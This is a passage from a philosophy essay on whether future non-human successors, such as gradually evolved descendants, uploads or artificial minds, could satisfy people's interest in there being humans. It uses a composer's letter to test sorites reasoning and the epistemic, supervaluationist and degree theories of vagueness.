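The original argument avoids the mistake because it uses "human" to mean members of *Homo sapiens* throughout. People make the mistake when they cite widespread horror at extinction as evidence that many people have an interest in there being humans. Scheffler's scenarios leave no successors, so a person horrified by them might just as well want there to be moral agents, or descendants, or someone to remember her.

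Defenders of replacement can make the same mistake in the other direction. They might argue that people want humanity to survive, that humanity includes any moral agents we create, and that people will therefore get what they want if artificial minds take over. Ord's definition makes the second premise true, but many people who want humanity to survive may mean something narrower by "humanity". If the people of 2490 read the composer's letter and decide to call their artificial children human, they can satisfy its wording but may still not give her the singers she asked for.

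## How vague boundaries affect the claim

Suppose the composer adds a footnote to her letter saying that by "human beings" she means members of *Homo sapiens*, and that she counts an animal as a member if it descends from people alive today and could have children with them. We would then know which of the candidate meanings she had in mind, but some cases would remain unsettled, because being able to have children together is a matter of degree. Horses and donkeys produce mules, which are nearly always sterile, though a few female mules have had foals. If one in fifty couples with a partner from each of two future populations could conceive, and half of their children were sterile, a biologist could know all of this and still not know whether to say that the two populations "could" have children together.

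The past has borderline cases too. Mogensen mentions Neanderthals, Denisovans and Australopithecines as creatures we might be unsure whether to count as human. Some of that doubt comes from ambiguity, since scientists also use "human" for the whole genus *Homo*. But the genus has no sharp beginning either, since presumably no Australopithecine ever gave birth to a baby of a plainly different kind from herself.

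### A thousand generations

Imagine 1,000 generations of 25 years each, beginning with the children born this year. Evolution alone would probably not produce a new species in 25,000 years, so suppose that parents in each generation also make tiny genetic changes. Everyone up to generation 300 is clearly human, everyone from generation 700 onwards is clearly not, and the generations in between are borderline.

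The composer's example needs adjusting, because the year 3000 falls around generation 40, when everyone is still clearly human. Suppose instead that her scores lie in a vault, and only one generation will ever open it and sing them. We can then ask whether any given generation's singing would satisfy her interest in having human singers.

The following argument seems to show that it always would.

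1. Generation 1 is human.
2. If one generation is human, so is the next.
3. So generation 1,000 is human.

Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), Eubulides, in the fourth century BC, is the usual candidate for its inventor. In the heap version, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap. The second premise is just as tempting when applied to generations, because no mother in the series differs from her daughter much more than mothers and daughters differ now.

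If the argument worked, nobody who wanted there to be humans could be disappointed by evolved descendants, however strange. But the same reasoning also works backwards: generation 1,000 is not human, and if one generation is not human, neither is the one before it, so the children born this year are not human. Something must be wrong with reasoning that can prove both that our distant descendants are human and that this year's children are not.

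The second step is the obvious one to reject. But if generation 1 is human and generation 1,000 is not, ordinary logic implies that there is a last human generation, whose children are not human, which is also hard to believe. Philosophers disagree about how to treat this boundary.

### A last human generation that nobody can identify

Timothy Williamson holds in *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997) that a statement about a borderline case is either true or false, but that we cannot know which. On this view, called the epistemic view, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and there is a sharp line between the last human generation and the next. Suppose the last human generation is generation 437. If its members open the vault, the composer gets what she wanted. If their children open it 25 years later instead, she does not, though nobody will ever know that her wish went unfulfilled.

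Williamson explains our ignorance by saying that knowledge needs a margin for error. Suppose generation 437 is the last human one, and someone judges that it is human. She is right, but she could easily have said the same about generation 438 and been wrong. Because she is right by luck, she does not know that generation 437 is human. We can know that a generation is human only if its neighbours are human as well.

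The line falls at 437 because of how people use the word "human". Williamson thinks the boundary depends on the habits of many speakers, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. If those habits change, the boundary may move. The people of generation 600 might therefore be right to call themselves "human" in their own language without being human in the sense used in the composer's letter.

On the epistemic view, the claim that no non-human successor satisfies the composer's interest is true. Each generation either would satisfy the interest or would not, but we can't know which in borderline cases.

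Even supporters of this view admit that it is counterintuitive. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, reviews the best defences he knows, by Williamson and Roy Sorensen, and finds them resourceful but in the end "merely" tours de force. Another doubt is especially relevant to what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Hartry Field denies that a rational man can fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age. Similarly, if the composer could learn everything about generation 500, including their genes, their fertility and how they sing, it would be odd for her to hope that they were also on the human side of a hidden line.

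A defender of the epistemic view can reply with an argument about betting. Any of the 400 generations from 300 to 699 could be the last human one. If you bet against each of them, you must lose once, because otherwise the change from human to non-human would never happen. So you should give each generation a small chance of being the last human one. But a bookmaker who accepted these bets would have to trust that one of them was, which Field doubts.

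### Every permissible way of drawing the line

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Kit Fine (1975) treats vagueness as a gap in meaning and invents a word to illustrate this. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't cover 13, 14 or 15, and no research will reveal whether they are nice. The use of "human" might similarly leave undecided whether generations 301 to 699 are human.

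We could close the gap by choosing a last human generation. Each permissible choice is called a sharpening, and the example allows 400 of them, from generation 300 to generation 699. On Fine's account, known as supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every sharpening, and neither true nor false if it is true on some and false on others.

The sentence "Generation 500 would satisfy the composer's interest" is true on the 200 sharpenings that put the last human generation at 500 or later and false on the 200 that put it at 499 or earlier, so it is neither true nor false.

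The sentence "No non-human successor would satisfy her interest" does better. If we draw the line after generation 420, everyone from generation 421 onwards is non-human and can't satisfy an interest in human singers. The same reasoning works wherever we draw the line, so the sentence is true on every sharpening and therefore true.

A generalisation can be true even if some of the cases it covers have no answer, as an example from Fine shows. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red. It is neither true that the blob is pink nor true that it is red, but it is false that the blob is both, because no way of making the words precise could put it in both categories. If we move the boundary of one word, the boundary of the other moves with it. Fine calls this "penumbral connection". "Non-human" and "satisfies an interest in human singers" are connected in the same way.

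This only works if "human" has the same sharpening in "non-human successor" as in the composer's interest. The philosopher David Lewis noticed that we can give a word two meanings in one sentence, as in "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". If we drew the line for "non-human successor" after generation 400 but the line for the composer's interest after generation 600, then generation 500 would be non-human successors who satisfied her interest. Drawing two lines is a muddle when she and we are using the same word, but it would not be if what she wanted had a boundary of its own.

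Supervaluationism has an odd consequence. "Some generation is the last human one" is true because it is true on every sharpening, yet it isn't true of any particular generation that it is the last. This is like hearing that someone at the party took your coat, though it isn't true of any particular guest that he took it. Supervaluationists reply that the line would be sharp only if some particular generation were definitely the last. Rosanna Keefe accepts the oddity because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals. Fine himself later became dissatisfied with the theory, and now thinks indeterminacy belongs to a whole range of cases and not to any single one.

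### Degrees of being human

Another approach gives up the idea that a sentence is either wholly true or not true at all. On a degree theory, truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1, and as a man loses his hair "He is bald" becomes steadily truer. Suppose that being human fades in a straight line between generations 300 and 700. The degree to which generation *n* is human is then

(700 − *n*) ÷ 400.

Generation 500 is human to degree 200 ÷ 400 = 0.5, and generation 600 to degree 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25.

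To work out the general claim, we need rules for combining degrees of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the usual ones. If a sentence is true to degree *x*, its denial is true to degree 1 − *x*. If A is true to degree *x* and B to degree *y*, the logician Jan Łukasiewicz's rule makes "if A then B" true to degree 1 or 1 − *x* + *y*, whichever is smaller. A conditional is therefore fully true unless B is less true than A, in which case its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference.

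These rules give an appealing account of the sorites paradox. In the borderline region, each generation is 0.0025 (1 ÷ 400) less human than the one before. "If this generation is human, so is the next" is therefore true to degree 0.9975, which explains why we are inclined to accept it. But 400 losses of 0.0025 add up to 1, so generation 700 is human to degree 0.

One form of the general claim is "If a generation is not human, it does not satisfy the composer's interest". Since she wants human singers, a generation satisfies her interest to exactly the degree that it is human. Generation 500 is non-human to degree 0.5 and fails to satisfy her interest to degree 0.5, so the conditional is true to degree 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. For generation 600, it is true to degree 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 = 1. A claim about all generations is as true as its least true instance. Every instance here is fully true, so the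 general claim is too.

We could also express the claim as a denied conjunction, "No generation is both non-human and a satisfier of her interest", which is equivalent in ordinary logic. But the simplest rule for "and" gives a conjunction the lower of its two parts' degrees of truth, and this leads to a different result. For generation 500, both parts are true to degree 0.5, so the conjunction is too, and its denial is true to degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

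| Generation | Human, and so satisfies her interest | Not human | General claim as a conditional | As a denied conjunction (lower-value "and") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 600 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 700 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On this version the general claim is only half true, because it is only half true of generation 500. Fuzzy logicians also use a stronger "and", which adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result is negative. For generation 500 this gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so the denial is fully true, as it is for every other generation. Whether the general claim is fully true or half true can therefore depend on which "and" we use.

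Fine would attribute this to a deeper fault. "Generation 500 is human and generation 500 is human" only repeats "Generation 500 is human", so it should have the same value, 0.5. "Generation 500 is human and generation 500 is not human" is a contradiction, which Fine thinks is just false. But the parts of both sentences have a value of 0.5, so no rule that uses only those values can give both answers. The lower-value "and" gives both sentences 0.5, and the stronger "and" gives both 0. This seems to be a serious problem, though a defender might say that contradictions about borderline cases really are half true, since people do say of a balding man that he is bald and he isn't.

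The numbers also need an explanation. One suggestion is that 0.25 means a quarter of competent judges would call generation 600 human. This gives the figure a meaning, but there may be no single scale of being human. Colours differ in hue, brightness and saturation, so there may be no clear answer as to which of two reddish patches is redder. Similarly, if one generation had bodies more like ours and another had minds more like ours, neither might be clearly more human.

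Even if we could measure how human the singers were, we might still not know how content the composer should be. She might consider generation 600 almost as good as fully human singers, or she might be satisfied only by fully human ones. Similarly, if a woman wants to marry a bachelor and her fiancé is a quarter of the way through his divorce, she doesn't get a quarter of what she wanted.

### Clear cases

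The lack of a sharp line between human and non-human still leaves clear cases on either side, just as twilight leaves midnight clearly night. Everyone in this dispute can accept that generation 100 is human and generation 900 is not. We can also say that a choir of artificial minds is non-human, because people built it and it did not develop through a series of borderline generations.

The general claim also survives, except in its half-true version. It survives easily because it amounts to little more than the claim that non-human singers are not human singers. Applying it to a particular generation is more informative, and there vagueness makes a difference. From generation 301 to generation 699, a span of nearly ten thousand years, the answer to whether the composer would get her human singers is unknowable, unsettled or partly yes, depending on which theory is right.

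The example makes the edges of this period look sharper than they would be. It would be strange if everyone in generation 300 were clearly human and their children were doubtful cases. We can't say exactly when the borderline cases begin, so there seem to be borderline cases of borderline cases. This is a particular problem for a degree theory, which replaces one sharp line with infinitely many. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury complained that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". Williamson thinks his own theory predicts this further vagueness, since our knowledge of which cases are clear is also inexact. Either way, the uncertain region may start before generation 300 and end after generation 700, but it won't include the children born this year.

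### Cases the composer never considered

So far the composer has known exactly what she wanted, and only the word "human" has been vague. The problem is harder if what she wants is also unsettled. Suppose she never wrote the footnote and, like nearly everyone who has ever lived, never thought about uploaded minds. Would a choir of uploads give her what she wanted?

She may learn every fact about the uploads and still be unable to answer. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described this situation in a 1902 dictionary entry. He called a statement vague when it is uncertain in itself whether the speaker would have taken her words to allow or exclude some possible circumstance she never contemplated. He wrote that this uncertainty arises "because the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate", not because we know too little about her.

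We should expect this with unfamiliar cases, since people don't work out rules for decisions they never have to make. W. V. O. Quine had similar suspicions about puzzles of personal identity. In John Locke's story, a prince and a cobbler wake up with each other's memories. Our past use of "same person" doesn't settle whether they have swapped bodies or minds, because nobody we knew ever woke up with someone else's memories. The composer has the same problem, since every singer she ever heard was human in all the usual senses at once.

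We can also be too quick to decide that a question has no definite answer. A snake's tail begins where its ribs stop, yet people ask where it begins as though there were no answer. Israel Scheffler (a different philosopher from Samuel Scheffler) warned against such hasty verdicts. Before we conclude that the composer's interest has no definite content, we should put the substitution test to her.

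Suppose that she is appalled as soon as we describe the uploads, and reminds us that she has never let anyone use recordings at her concerts because she wants to hear people breathe. She seems to have discovered something about an interest she already had, because her answer explains what she was doing years before we asked. But suppose instead that her answer depends on when we ask. The uploads seem reassuringly human to her just after we describe the artificial choir, but ghostly after she has spent an evening with her own choir. Eventually she decides that uploads will do. It is hard to believe that she has found out what she wanted all along, since a different conversation would have led her to the opposite conclusion.

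The composer has probably decided something, which is fine because people have some authority over their own aims, though much less over the meanings of words. You can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it to. But a woman who has never thought about whether she wants a garden or a balcony can choose a balcony, and from then on a balcony will satisfy her. If the composer decides in favour of uploads, they can satisfy the interest she has from then on, but her decision doesn't show that they would have satisfied the interest she had before.

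If she dies without considering the question, nobody else can decide it for her. Her heirs could announce that uploads count, but that would change the question. We would do the same if we asked whether cutting off one of a two-headed man's heads decapitates him, and got the answer yes by stipulating that "decapitate" means "remove a head".

If there is no answer, the composer has a definite complaint about an empty planet in the year 3000, and perhaps about a choir of aliens. She has no definite complaint about the uploads, because it is indeterminate whether they have given her what she wanted.

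A defender of the epistemic view might reject this conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williamson thinks that if nothing makes a claim true, it is false. On that rule, if nothing in the composer's life made her interest extend to uploads, it did not extend to them, and a future with uploads but no humans would frustrate it. This would strongly support the argument that successors can't satisfy such interests, but it seems too quick. Nothing in her life made her interest exclude uploads either, and the rule alone doesn't determine whether we should start with the claim that they are included or the claim that they are excluded.

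This kind of indeterminacy is a more serious problem for the general claim than the sorites was. The claim held despite vagueness there because the composer's interest and the phrase "non-human successor" had the same boundary. An upload is clearly not a member of *Homo sapiens*, but it may be a borderline case of what she wanted. If so, it is not definitely true that no successor outside *Homo sapiens* could satisfy her interest. This problem does not arise for someone who has thought about uploads and still wants members of the species.

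### Questions with no further answer

Derek Parfit thought that some questions about personal identity were empty. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined surgeons who could replace any proportion of your cells with cells that resembled Greta Garbo's. If they replaced a few, you would wake up much as before, but if they replaced them all, the person who woke up would be somebody like Garbo, with none of your memories. Parfit thought that somewhere in the middle, the question "Will that person be me?" would have no answer beyond the facts about which cells and memories remained, and that saying yes or no would only be choosing how to describe those facts.

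He compared people with clubs. A club stops meeting, and some years later a few of its members start a club with the same name and rules. Have they revived the old club or founded a new one? Once we know who met and when, there may be nothing more to find out.

If "Is generation 500 human?" is empty in this way, Parfit would ask instead which relations matter. He thought that what matters in one person's survival is the connection between earlier and later memories, intentions and character traits, rather than identity. The composer could similarly ask what matters to her about the singers. She might care that they learned the songs from people who had learned them from others, that they know what it is to be out of breath, or that they had grandmothers. If all of this is true of generation 500, as it might be, she would have little reason to worry about whether to call them human.

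This advice seems right for borderline cases. If she knew all of this about generation 500 and still wanted to know whether they were *really* human, it would be hard to say what she was asking, unless the epistemic view is correct. But it would be a mistake to extend the advice to every case, because it is not an empty question whether a cat is human, or whether a member of generation 900 is human in the footnote's sense.

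Parfit also believed that identity is not what matters even when the question of identity has an answer. Applied to our species, that idea would threaten the composer's interest much more directly, since it suggests that she should care about the memories and the teaching rather than the human beings. But she could reply that his reasons concern what it is rational to want in one's own survival, and that someone can accept them and still care about a particular thing, as a widow does when she refuses to swap her wedding ring for another.

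### Gradual and sudden change

When change is gradual, it can easily feel as if nobody ever loses anything. Diana Raffman's work on the sorites suggests that this is partly because we put two neighbours in a series in the same category, whichever category that is, when we compare them side by side. A mother in generation 437 and her daughter in generation 438 would never meet anyone who seemed to be in a different category from them.

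The philosopher Dorothy Edgington points out that dieters face the same difficulty. Each chocolate makes no difference to your weight that you care about, but many chocolates together do. Similarly, if the composer wants human singers and the vault opens in generation 900, she doesn't get them, even though every mother along the way resembled her daughter.

The same difficulty affects Mogensen's suggestion that we might count future people as human if the changes that led to them could be ratified. Suppose that parents in each generation thoughtfully approve the small changes they make in their children, and this continues until generation 1,000. The parents in generation 1 might still be horrified by generation 1,000. If each generation only has to approve the next step, the steps could lead almost anywhere, but if the present generation also has to approve the final result, the size of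 the steps hardly matters.

If a composer also wanted an unbroken succession of singers, continued teaching would provide it. The change in the singers would not have to be gradual, because teaching could continue even if the pupils changed quite quickly.

Sudden replacement usually involves no borderline cases. If the last human being dies in 2500 and artificial minds open the vault the following year, the singers are clearly not human. Someone who wants machines to replace us over a few decades therefore cannot rely on the lack of a sharp boundary in human evolution.

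A faster change would shorten the borderline period, but the word "human" would be just as vague. Suppose the changes in the example took ten generations instead of a thousand. Generation 3 would clearly be human, generation 7 clearly would not, and generations 4, 5 and 6 would be borderline. The borderline period would last 75 years instead of nearly ten thousand. If people replaced their brains with machinery a piece at a time, all the borderline cases might occur within a single life.

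### How many people humanity needs

A choir has a hundred human singers. Each year one retires and an artificial singer takes their place, so after a hundred years no human singers are left. Every singer was clearly human or clearly not, but no year was clearly the one in which the choir stopped being a human choir. The vagueness is in how many human singers a human choir needs, so it would remain even if "human" were perfectly precise.

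Finneron-Burns raises the same issue about humanity, which she compares to a forest. A forest lasts only if new trees replace the ones that die, but nobody can say exactly how many trees make a forest or how many people make up humanity. She says one person may not be enough, but asks whether two or three would be. She takes the lack of a clear answer as further evidence that it isn't very useful to define humanity as human beings collectively.

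That seems unfair to the definition. Nobody can say how many trees make a forest, but foresters find the word useful, and the Amazon is clearly a forest, while three apple trees in a garden are not. Her own definition, which requires people to flourish, is also vague, because there is no exact point at which a life that has been going badly starts to go well.

The number of survivors matters more to some people than to others. Two might be enough for the composer, but somebody who loves humanity for its cities and its arguments might feel that it had already ended when ten thousand people were left. Someone else might think that it still existed then. They could agree about how many people were left, and neither would be misusing the word "humanity".

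The boundary between one living person and none is much sharper, as long as it is clear what counts as human. Losing one person out of eight billion doesn't end humanity, but the same isn't true at every stage of the decline. Once the last person dies, there are no human singers, however few she had been willing to accept.
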